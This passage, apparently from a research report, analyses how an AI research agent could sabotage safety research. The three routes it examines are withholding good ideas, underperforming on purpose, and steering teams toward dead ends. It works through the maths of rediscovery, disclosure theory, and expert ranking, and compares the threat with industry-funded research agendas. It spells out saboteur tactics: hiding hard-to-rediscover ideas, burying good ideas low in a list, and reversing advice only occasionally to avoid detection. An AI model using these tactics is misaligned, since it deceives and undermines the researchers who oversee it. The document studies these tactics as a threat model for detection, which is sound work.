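The transformer result also suggests that a small test can undervalue a very good idea. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older network was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Researchers who tested only small models would have seen that the transformer was better but underestimated by how much.

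Safdar and Saadeldin found that a single early change produced about 80% of their agent's total improvement on one image benchmark. The result comes from one run on one problem, and the starting design was weak, so an early change could improve it a lot.

Economic growth alone doesn't show that the values of ideas have a heavy tail. In a model by the economist Samuel Kortum, each new idea is a random draw, the economy uses only the best one so far, and steady growth requires a heavy (Pareto) tail. But Jones (2022) showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that thin-tailed distributions such as the exponential can also produce steady growth if researchers search through combinations of existing ideas, because the number of combinations rises so fast. He thinks the long rise in the number of patents and publications supports the thin-tailed version.

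The value of research is probably spread more unequally than an exponential distribution implies. A lognormal or Pareto distribution in which the best 1% of outcomes account for between 10% and 30% of the value seems a reasonable guess.

But all of this evidence concerns how work turned out, and an agent has to decide beforehand what to withhold. Expected values are less spread out than results, because any great success depends partly on luck that nobody could have foreseen. Scherer and Harhoff advise funders to support a sizeable array of projects, which suggests that people can't easily pick the winners. Suppose that values follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 and an agent withholds 1% of the ideas, but only half of those belong in the top 1% and the rest are ordinary. The loss falls from 22% to about 11%, which is still far more than the loss from random omissions. A more capable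 agent would presumably predict better, and so could do more damage by withholding the same number of ideas.

### Delay and rediscovery

If an AI withholds an idea, someone else may still find it later. If others would find it at a constant average rate of r per year, the expected delay is 1/r years, and the chance that no one has found it by a deadline T years away is e^(−rT).

As an illustration, take r = 0.5 and a deadline two years away, when a company plans to deploy a system that the idea would help to test. The expected delay is two years, and the chance that the idea is still missing at the deadline is e^(−1), or 37%. The result is sensitive to r:

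| Rediscovery rate r | Expected delay | Chance still missing after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 82% |
| 0.5 a year | 2 years | 37% |
| 2 a year | 6 months | 2% |

The loss also depends on when the idea is useful. If the idea matters only at the deadline and works as soon as someone thinks of it, the expected loss is 37% of its value. If it first needs a year of development, someone has to find it within the first year, and the chance of missing the deadline rises to 61%. If the idea is equally useful throughout the two years, the program loses its use until someone rediscovers it, for an expected loss of (1 − e^(−rT))/r years, or about 1.26 of the two years.

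Rediscovery reduces the losses in the earlier calculations. If every withheld idea had r = 0.5 and mattered only at the two-year deadline, withholding the best 1% would reduce total value by about 2% instead of 5.6% under the exponential distribution. Under the Pareto distributions, the loss would be about 8% instead of 22% at a = 1.5, and 19% instead of 53% at a = 1.16.

A saboteur could limit this relief by withholding ideas that others are unlikely to find. Suppose two ideas are each worth 100 at the deadline, one with r = 2 and the other with r = 0.1. The expected loss from withholding the easily found idea is about 2, compared with about 82 for the obscure one. The agent would have to guess which ideas are obscure, but it may have some basis for guessing if it has read most of the published literature.

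A constant r is a simplification, because related discoveries can make an idea easier to find over time and steering can make it harder. For example, if a respected laboratory abandons an approach, other groups might take that as a sign that it doesn't work.

### Why copies of one model add less

When groups search independently, their rates of finding an idea add. If each group's rate is 0.1 a year, five groups give r = 0.5 and a 37% chance that none of them has found the idea after two years. Ten groups give r = 1 and a 14% chance.

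The contributions of ten copies of one model don't add up in this way. If a shared aim leads them all to withhold an idea, together they contribute almost nothing to r. Honest copies contribute more, but their common training inclines them toward the same ideas and leaves them with the same blind spots.

Shared blind spots can have a large effect. Suppose each researcher has a 50% chance of being able to find a particular idea, and those who can find it do so at a rate of once a year. With a single researcher, the chance that the idea is still missing after two years is 57%. With ten independent researchers, it falls to about 0.3%, because at least one of them is almost certainly able to find the idea. With ten copies of a model that are either all able to find it or all unable to, the chance falls only to 50%, and a thousand copies would do no better.

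Real copies would probably fall between these cases, since their answers vary and they may work from different materials. Researchers using different models are also less independent than they look if those models share some blind spots.

The same problem limits how good a program's best idea is likely to be. Jones shows that when the values of ideas follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter a, the value of the best of K independent ideas grows roughly in proportion to K^(1/a). At a = 1.5, ten times as many independent ideas would make the best one about 4.6 times as valuable. Ten copies of an AI system that return much the same ideas leave K almost unchanged, even if their combined list is long.

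Counting the groups in a field can therefore overestimate r. If five laboratories all rely on the same sabotaging model for ideas, their chance of finding an idea it withholds depends mostly on the people who still look for ideas without it. This is one reason to reserve part of a research budget for those people.

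## Withheld ideas and deliberate underperformance at generating ideas

When a team asks an AI system for research ideas and gets nothing good, the system may have no good ideas or may be withholding them. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows a product's quality and decides whether to disclose it to the buyer. Buyers can sometimes infer a great deal from a seller's silence, but a research team can infer much less from an AI system's failure to offer good ideas.

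### What a seller's silence reveals

Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller may be unable to hide anything by staying silent. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The seller knows the quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. The seller can prove the quality or say nothing, but can't lie.

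If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 0.5. Sellers with quality above 0.5 would then earn more by proving it. Once they do, the remaining sellers have an average quality of 0.25, so buyers offer them only 0.25, and those between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by proving their quality too. This continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has the lowest possible quality and offer 0, so every seller with higher quality discloses it.

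Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that this reasoning fails if the silent party may not have the information. Suppose the seller knows the quality with probability one-half, and an uninformed seller can't prove that they are uninformed. Informed sellers disclose any quality above some cutoff c. A seller at the cutoff must earn the same by disclosing or staying silent, so c is also the price that buyers pay a silent seller.

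That price is an average over two groups. Uninformed sellers have probability 1/2 and average quality 1/2, while informed sellers below the cutoff have probability c/2 and average quality c/2. So:

c = (1/2 × 1/2 + c/2 × c/2) / (1/2 + c/2)

This simplifies to c² + 2c − 1 = 0, which gives c = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed sellers with quality below 0.41 keep quiet, and they make up about 29% of all silent sellers. Silence is more revealing when the silent party is more likely to know something, so the cutoff would fall to 0.24 if sellers knew the quality 90% of the time, and to 0.09 if they knew it 99% of the time.

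A model that sabotages research would hide good news rather than bad. Suppose an adviser has a one-half chance of knowing the quality of the best untried idea on some question, again uniform from 0 to 1, and wants the team's estimate of that quality to be as low as possible. The adviser would mention an idea whose quality is below some cutoff and hide one above it. Reversing Dye's calculation gives a cutoff of 1 − 0.41, or 0.59. A team that understands the adviser's motive should therefore respond to silence by raising its estimate of the best idea's quality from 0.5 to 0.59. If the adviser always knew the quality, the team would take silence as a sign that a superb idea exists.

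### Knowing that a good idea exists

A team that correctly infers that a good idea exists still can't build or test it, because the team doesn't know what the idea is. This differs from the case of a buyer, who only needs to infer a product's quality correctly to choose a price.

Sellers face pressure to disclose because they lose money when buyers grow suspicious. A model that withholds an idea faces little such pressure as long as the suspicious team can't find the idea. If the model aims to keep the team from using good ideas, rather than from believing in them, it can hide every good idea even from a team that fully understands its strategy.

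The inference is more useful against steering than against withholding. If a model says oddly little about one of two familiar approaches, the team can examine that approach themselves. If the model withholds an idea the team doesn't know about, they can only keep searching, or ask other people and models to search, without any hint of where to look.

Disclosure theory also assumes that buyers know what the seller wants, but a research team usually doesn't know whether its model is hiding anything. Suppose the team in the example thinks there is a 5% chance that its adviser is sabotaging it, and assumes that an honest adviser would report whatever it knew. Silence then raises the team's estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

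Finally, the sellers in these examples can prove what they know, but a model usually can't prove that its idea is a good one. A saboteur might even mention its best idea in one dull line near the bottom of a list, and the team might overlook it.

### Two models with the same record

Dye's calculation requires knowing how often the seller is informed. The equivalent for a research model is how often it finds a good idea when it does its best, and evaluators can't infer that rate from the ideas it states.

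Suppose Model A is honest, finds a good idea on 10% of questions and states every one. Model B is more capable and finds a good idea on 30% of questions, but states only a third of them, chosen at random. Over 1,000 similar questions, each model would state about 100 good ideas, but Model B would also withhold about 200.

Let f be the chance that a model finds a good idea and s the chance that it states an idea it has found. A good idea then appears in the record with probability f × s, which is 0.1 for both models. If the questions are independent, the chance of seeing exactly k good ideas on n questions is the same for both:

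P(k) = (n choose k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k)

Any evidence the team collects here is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it should not change the team's mind about which is true. A team that initially saw a 5% chance that it had model B should still see a 5% chance after a million questions. More data would make the estimate of f × s more precise but would not separate f from s.

Deliberate underperformance produces the same record. Suppose model C could find good ideas on 30% of questions but really tries on only a third of them. It will then also state good ideas on 10% of questions.

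A real record contains more than a count. It might also show that model B took longer to answer, or that its ideas varied unusually in quality. But the team could interpret such differences only if it knew how an honest, weaker model would behave, and a capable model could probably imitate one. If model B withheld its best ideas instead of a random selection, its stated ideas would be less impressive, as the team would also expect from a less able model.

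Separating the models therefore takes some further assumption. Several would work if they were true:

- **Other abilities predict ideation.** If honest models with similar coding skill find good ideas on 30% of questions, a record of 10% looks suspicious. This requires some models that the team knows to be honest, and a relationship that still holds for newer ones.
- **The model withholds only on some topics.** Model B might have no reason to hide ideas about image recognition. It would then state good ideas on 30% of those questions and 10% of safety questions, while model A would manage 10% on both. The two sets of questions would have to be equally hard, and model B would have to miss the point of the comparison.
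- **Withheld ideas leave traces.** A reader of model B's written reasoning might then find the missing 200, but model C has none to find.
- **Training restores full effort.** If rewarding good ideas quickly raised model B to 30% and left model A near 10%, the jump would give model B away. This requires a reward that recognises good ideas, and a model that doesn't resist the training.

Asking questions to which the team already knows a good answer doesn't help by itself. The team then knows there was an idea to find, but models A and B each still state it 10% of the time.

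### How good models are at generating research ideas

A team with a reliable estimate of how well models generate ideas when they are trying would at least know what to expect. Researchers have run many comparisons of model and human ideas, but all of them measure only the ideas that models state, and the researchers generally assume that the models are trying.

An early comparison of AI and human research ideas is now mainly of historical interest, since the model it tested is more than two years old. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers, who were paid to write one each, with ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same seven topics. A language model put every proposal into the same style to disguise its origin. Seventy-nine expert reviewers then scored the proposals from 1 to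 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The AI ideas also had a higher average overall score, 4.85 against 4.68, but that difference was not significant.

The human writers weren't giving their best ideas either. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. They weren't trying to sabotage anything, and the top five ideas earned a $1,000 bonus. So a person's answer to an ordinary request for an idea can fall well short of their best.

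Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas the agent produced on each topic were also distinct from one another. If a model runs out of new ideas after a few hundred, a team can't take that as a sign that it is withholding others.

The follow-up tested whether good-looking ideas lead to good research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI idea from the earlier study. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The average scores before and after the work were:

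| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects the difference was not significant when each idea counted once. Scores before the work were generally weak predictors of scores after it. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and high costs.

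This result makes sabotage harder to recognise. A model that deliberately proposed attractive ideas that were unlikely to succeed would produce much the same pattern as this model, which nobody suspected of sabotage. But the study covered only new ways of prompting language models, and a more recent model might do better.

More recent models have done badly on open-ended research when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing for a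 leading conference, and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems when it was given one of the tasks.

Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The main weakness came later, when the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, usually after small or poorly designed tests. Neither agent fundamentally changed course afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having seen some basic positive results from one method.

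A saboteur could behave the same way, stating a good idea and then letting it fail. Kirgis and colleagues give innocent explanations, though they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged poorly or became locked into early conclusions. They found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with stronger models on more papers.

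Agents seem to do much better when they receive a score for their work. In the alignment project described earlier, agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models, and starting from a human idea did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues also gave each of five agents working together a different human idea, which didn't help either. If the agents had been neglecting good approaches that the human researchers knew of, the human ideas should have helped.

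The test can't rule out withholding, though. All the agents read the same literature survey, so those without a human idea still had access to plenty of human thinking. Agents that received a human idea could abandon it after a fair try. The human ideas also may not have been very good, since on three of the seven problems humans worked on, none scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. An idea that neither the agents nor the 28 researchers stated could not affect the comparison.

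Another experiment in the same project showed that agents could produce more original work than they usually did. By default, they tended to settle on one kind of method for each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues then ran agents that could proceed only if a language model judged their proposal sufficiently novel. The winning sycophancy method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 (the human ideas scored 36), and it did at least as well on the benchmarks. In open-ended behavioural tests, the more novel sycophancy method did worse, but a similarly novel method for power-seeking did much better. A model's usual answers can therefore understate its ability even when it has no intent to withhold, so a team that wants an accurate baseline has to prompt it in more than one way.

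The largest recent comparison of AI and human research ideas, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers whole research fields. Agents based on six language models received a collection of papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, including automated research itself. A language model then compared each proposal with similar human papers from 2026 by type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The proposals covered the ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as those papers covered one another's ideas. With up to 17 times as many agents, coverage still levelled off far below the human level.

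A brilliant proposal would count as a miss here if no human had pursued it, so a low score doesn't prove that the ideas were bad. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by having experts rate proposals without telling them the source. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak rather than overlooked. Some of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may understate what the best models can do.

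As of late 2026, the published evidence suggests that models generate good approaches to problems with a clear score but produce good open-ended research much less reliably. A poor list of ideas on an open-ended safety question is therefore only weak evidence of withholding, because an honest model would give a similar list. It would be stronger evidence if researchers had established that honest models usually do well on such questions.

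### Why it is hard to train models to give their best ideas

Developers can train a model to write better code through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. They run the code and reward the model when the code passes the tests. To train a model to give its best ideas, developers need a reward that is higher for its best idea than for a merely respectable one. If both receive the same score, the training doesn't favour either.

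*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, describes idea generation as the hardest to verify of the stages of creating research. It reports that models can produce ideas that look novel and well motivated but often struggle to produce ones that hold up when carried out.

The most trustworthy reward would come from doing the research, which is slow and expensive. In the 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and paid reviewers $50 a review, which comes to roughly $2,900 an idea before computing costs. Scoring a training batch of 256 ideas would cost over $700,000 and take up to three months. Many safety ideas would take longer to score because their value depends on how future models behave, and ideas that nobody pursues would never receive a reward.

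Automating the experiments makes the reward arrive sooner. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. They used it to train a language model to propose better ways of training other models. The average idea improved, but the best did not, and the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

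The reward probably contributed to this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same kind of training and reports that an idea received a reward of zero if its code failed to run. An ambitious idea that is hard to code can therefore receive a lower reward than a trivial one that works. Each batch of even these quick experiments needed 256 or 1,024 high-end chips running in parallel, depending on the problem.

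Automated scoring also works only for some kinds of research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) presents 100 tasks built from published papers. In 70 of them, the agent gets no signal of whether it is moving closer to a good answer. The 30 with a measurable target all involve incremental improvements, corrections to a method or extensions to new conditions, and none involves overturning a consensus or explaining a mechanism. Training on measurable targets alone would therefore give a model little direct practice at some of the most valuable kinds of idea.

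Developers could instead reward ideas that look promising to a judge. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citation data to train a model to judge ideas, then used that model's judgments to train another to propose ideas. The second model's ideas scored higher for potential impact than those of strong comparison models. A judge model allows ideas to be rewarded immediately, but a high predicted impact doesn't show that an idea works, and citations may be a poor guide to what makes AI systems safer.

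Judging safety proposals is difficult even for experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the 60% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

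A noisy judge can still provide a useful reward if its errors are random. A judge that is right 77% of the time needs about nine independent comparisons of the same two ideas to distinguish its preference from chance, while one that is right 60% of the time needs about 92. But a model asked the same question 92 times will tend to repeat its mistakes. In the 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues found a moderately negative correlation between how exciting AI ideas seemed before they were carried out and how exciting they seemed afterward. Rewarding early excitement could therefore make a model's ideas worse.

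A reward can only reinforce ideas that the model states, however accurately it measures their quality. Suppose a model that is withholding its best idea still states it once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 256 attempts would then have about a 23% chance of including the idea, and ten batches would have about a 92% chance. A saboteur would therefore have to withhold the idea very consistently to keep training from reinforcing it.

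## Steering research toward dead ends

When an agent steers research rather than withholding an idea, the team knows what the agent recommended, what the alternatives were, and how the chosen project turned out. In practice, though, the team can learn very little from the outcome about whether the advice was bad.

### Why failure proves little

Most good research bets fail, so the failure of one project is weak evidence that it was a dead end. Suppose that in some field a good bet succeeds 10% of the time and a dead end 2% of the time. A team thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent is steering it into dead ends. After n failures in a row, the odds of steering are:

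(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.98 / 0.90)^n

One failure raises the team's estimate from 20% to about 21%, and ten raise it to 37%. The team would need 51 consecutive failures to become 95% sure. If each project takes three months and the team runs one at a time, that would take almost 13 years.

The team would do better to judge the choice by the estimates people could reasonably have made beforehand, though those estimates can vary widely.

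### Two defensible rankings

Suppose a team can afford two of four equally expensive projects, and two advisers estimate each project's chance of success. Specialists would accept any estimate within the ranges shown.

| Project | Value if it works | Acceptable range | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60–80% | 65% | 75% |
| B | 50 | 20–40% | 25% | 35% |
| C | 200 | 5–15% | 12% | 6% |
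| D | 400 | 2–10% | 9% | 3% |

On the first adviser's figures, the expected values are 13, 12.5, 24 and 36, so the team should choose C and D. On the second adviser's figures, they are 15, 17.5, 12 and 12, so it should choose A and B. A specialist would not call any of either adviser's estimates unreasonable. The advisers disagree most about project D. Both 3% and 9% suggest that it probably won't work, but its expected value is three times as high at 9%.

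If the first adviser is right, C and D together are worth 60, while A and B together are worth only 25.5. If an agent privately agreed with the first adviser but gave the team the second adviser's figures, the team would lose more than half the expected value.

The outcomes would probably make the bad advice look good. On the first adviser's figures, a team steered toward A and B has a 74% chance of at least one success, while a team given honest advice to pursue C and D has an 80% chance that both fail.

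### How well experts rank proposals

If experts could rank proposals accurately, the acceptable ranges would be narrow and the team could catch bad advice by asking a few experts. The largest body of evidence about their accuracy comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications and the agency mostly funds the best-scoring ones until its money runs out.

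The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score from peer review committees, where lower is better. Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those publications had received by 2013, and related patents. Among applicants with similar publication records, career stages and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The committees were better at spotting exceptional work, since the same difference was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%.

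Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the scores would rank them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

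These findings are compatible because citations vary so much that scores can explain almost none of the variation and still matter on average. In the re-analysis, each additional percentile point was associated with about 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference corresponds to about 96 citations. The average grant in the full sample received 291. Some of this association may be spurious, because citation counts have risen over time and recent grants tend to have better scores. But if even half of it is real, a funder that ignored the scores would lose many citations over thousands of grants, although it could rarely show that the committee had been right about a particular grant.

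Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither can show how much the NIH lost by rejecting other applications. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones. If an agent recommended an obviously bad project, reviewers would probably reject it, but the agent would have much more freedom among projects that all look respectable.

Experts in AI research have also struggled with a simpler version of the task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which of two competing methods from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers worked on each of five topics, including alignment. The researchers judged 45 pairs from a deliberately difficult part of the data and spent about nine minutes on each.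 The majority vote of each group of five was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best researcher on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues identified after seeing the answers, was right only 60% of the time.

Individual researchers agreed with the majority vote on 75% of pairs. This is weak evidence of consensus, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with it about 69% of the time.

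With only 45 pairs, the 48.9% figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and a team choosing its next project would spend more than nine minutes on the decision. But the experts had an easier task than most teams do, because they had only two options, both methods were specific enough to test, and the benchmarks defined success. Safety researchers often have none of these advantages. Even when the safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed about a proposal, nobody knew whether they were right.

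Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs. Using a tool that searched older papers, it was right on 64.4% of the pairs the experts judged and on 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Models without this training did no better than guessing. The trained model was also right 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen.

The successful version gave only a verdict, so a team using it would have had to rely on its track record. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to reason before answering, its accuracy fell to about 48%. This limitation may not last, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on a similar task and presents an example in which the model gives reasons for its prediction.

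### Why weak ranking leaves room for steering

A team that can't rank proposals well can't easily tell that an agent has ranked them badly. But the agent can steer the team toward worse projects only if it can tell which ones are worse, and research outcomes are hard for models to predict too.

Suppose an agent can pick the better of two projects 64% of the time, while the team alone would do no better than chance, or 50%. If the agent is honest and the team follows its advice, the team chooses the better project 64% of the time. If the agent always recommends the project it judges worse, that rate falls to 36%, which is 14 percentage points lower than with no agent and 28 points lower than with an honest one. If the agent could pick the better project only 54% of the time, those gaps would shrink to 4 and 8 points.

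The potential for harm grows as models become better at judging research than the people they advise, which is also when people have the most reason to follow the models' advice.

An agent that always reversed its advice would eventually look worse than chance, but it could reverse only some of it. If it did so on one choice in ten, its accuracy would fall from 64% to about 61%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test at the 5% level, the team would need about 2,300 choices for which it knew how both projects would have turned out, and it usually learns the outcome of only one. A few reversals could still do serious harm if they affected the most important choices.

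Even a team with good reason to be suspicious would find it hard to prove that the agent had misled it. When specialists disagree, some will sincerely prefer the agent's ranking and may have good arguments for it, so the team would have to show that the agent itself believed something else.

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) found in preliminary experiments that a model could sway research decisions. However, the judge it misled was another model, and Anthropic was not yet worried about sabotage by the models available at the time.

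### What industry funding did to research agendas

Companies have influenced research agendas for decades, often by paying for honest work on convenient questions. Tobacco is the best-documented case. In 1954, the largest US tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill set up the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it.

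Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) described tobacco companies as one of the largest private sources of funding for outside biomedical researchers. Many of the recipients were eminent scientists, including Nobel laureates and members of the National Academy of Sciences. *Tobacco in Australia*, a reference work on smoking, says one purpose of the industry's research bodies was to keep "distraction" research, such as work on air pollution, in the public eye to deflect attention from tobacco.

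*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses this technique, in which a company funds or publicises accurate research that draws attention away from the harm its product does. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, coal smoke and early marriage as causes of lung disease. More recently, Coca-Cola funded research on exercise and obesity.

O'Connor and Freeborn use models of cause and effect to show that accurate research can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. In a simpler example, a disease has two possible causes, each independently present in a town with a probability of one-half, and either is enough to produce the disease. Once the disease appears, the chance that the first cause is present is two-thirds. If a sound study then shows that the second cause is present, that chance falls to one-half. If the first cause is also present, the reader is now further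 from the truth about it, even though the study is correct and the reader has reasoned correctly.

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that tobacco companies funded and spread research claiming that tobacco does not cause cancer, while their own documents show they knew smoking was dangerous. The tobacco case therefore involved false beliefs and ordinary sabotage of results, as well as research that was not done.

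The sugar industry's influence on dental research is a closer parallel to steering. According to *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, internal documents from 1959 to 1971 show that the industry drew attention away from ways to reduce sugar consumption. It did so by funding research into a vaccine against tooth decay and enzymes that break up dental plaque. Neither project required anyone to believe something false about sugar, and a vaccine would have been valuable if it had worked. The main loss was the work researchers might otherwise have done on eating less sugar.

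*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* examines the sugar industry's part in a US government programme on tooth decay, launched in 1971, that looked for ways to reduce the harm sugar does. It also documents that in 1954 the tobacco industry's new research committee hired the man who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation.

Evidence of a company's motive doesn't show how much the company changed the research. O'Connor and Freeborn report a dispute about another part of the sugar industry's record, its funding of research on dietary fat and heart disease. Johns and Oppenheimer argued in 2018 that the industry had funded mainstream scientists doing good work, and that there was little evidence the money directly affected their research. Egg and dairy groups were meanwhile paying for research on sugar and heart disease. Some of the distortion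 may cancel out when rival interests fund opposite sides, but copies of a single AI model would not provide that balance.

In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) looked for the same pattern across many fields. They searched for every empirical study of the subject up to September 2017 and found 36. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities that it can sell. Seven used internal company documents and described how industries had reshaped whole fields to support their policy and legal positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

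*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of projects funded by the food industry, in which 40% dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. The gap fits the industry's interests, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures alone why it arose or what the researchers would have studied without the money.

Some scholars doubt that commercial ties have shifted academic agendas much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes this disagreement and points out that many studies on both sides rely on asking researchers, who may not notice outside influences on what they choose to study.

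### How selective funding can mislead honest researchers

A funder can mislead a field without changing any researcher's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate this with drugs that doctors once prescribed widely to suppress irregular heartbeats, in the hope of preventing heart attacks.

Cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs could be dangerous and mainly measured patient deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. Those researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method gradually became standard, even among scientists with no industry funding.

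In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before the companies funded him, so he could truthfully say their money hadn't influenced his opinions.

To check that selection alone could have this effect, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments. One works 50% of the time and the other 45%. In each round, the researchers test whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs using the rules of probability. They use different methods, so some measure success rates that are too high or too low. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The more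 tests a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy that researcher's method.

A company then pays for extra tests by researchers whose methods exaggerate the success of the worse treatment by more than a set amount. If everyone runs 75 tests a round, each researcher has a 5% chance of passing on their method to the next newcomer. If the company pays for another 100 tests by one of them, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%. The funded researcher also produces more of the evidence that everyone else relies on.

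Even modest funding from the company made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. The company had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because it had nobody to favour. Communities with moderately varied methods often chose the worse treatment even without a company, and the funding made this more common.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to their model. The funder made matters worse when it supported the most productive researchers, because some of them were productive only thanks to the company. It helped when it ignored the tests that the company had paid for.

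The simulation shows that this kind of distortion is possible, but not how common it is. The historical case also ended in a false belief about whether the drugs worked, which a trial could correct, but no trial would have revealed an important question about heart disease that cardiologists had neglected.

An AI agent could steer a research field if many teams relied on it and it helped some lines of work more effectively than others. The favoured lines would yield more papers and attract more newcomers. This could happen even if every researcher were honest and none took the agent's advice on what to study.

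### Which evidence would exist for an AI system

Researchers established the industry cases in several ways, and only some of them would work for an AI system.

| Evidence | What it showed about industry | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Motives and plans, especially for tobacco and sugar | Records of what the agent wrote, which may contain no plan |
| Topics compared by funder | Sponsored research favours what companies can sell | Topics compared by which model a team used, if any |
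| Surveys and interviews | Researchers know that funding can influence them | Interviews with the people who used the agent |
| History of a field | Funders backed people who already held convenient views | Records of which projects received the agent's help |

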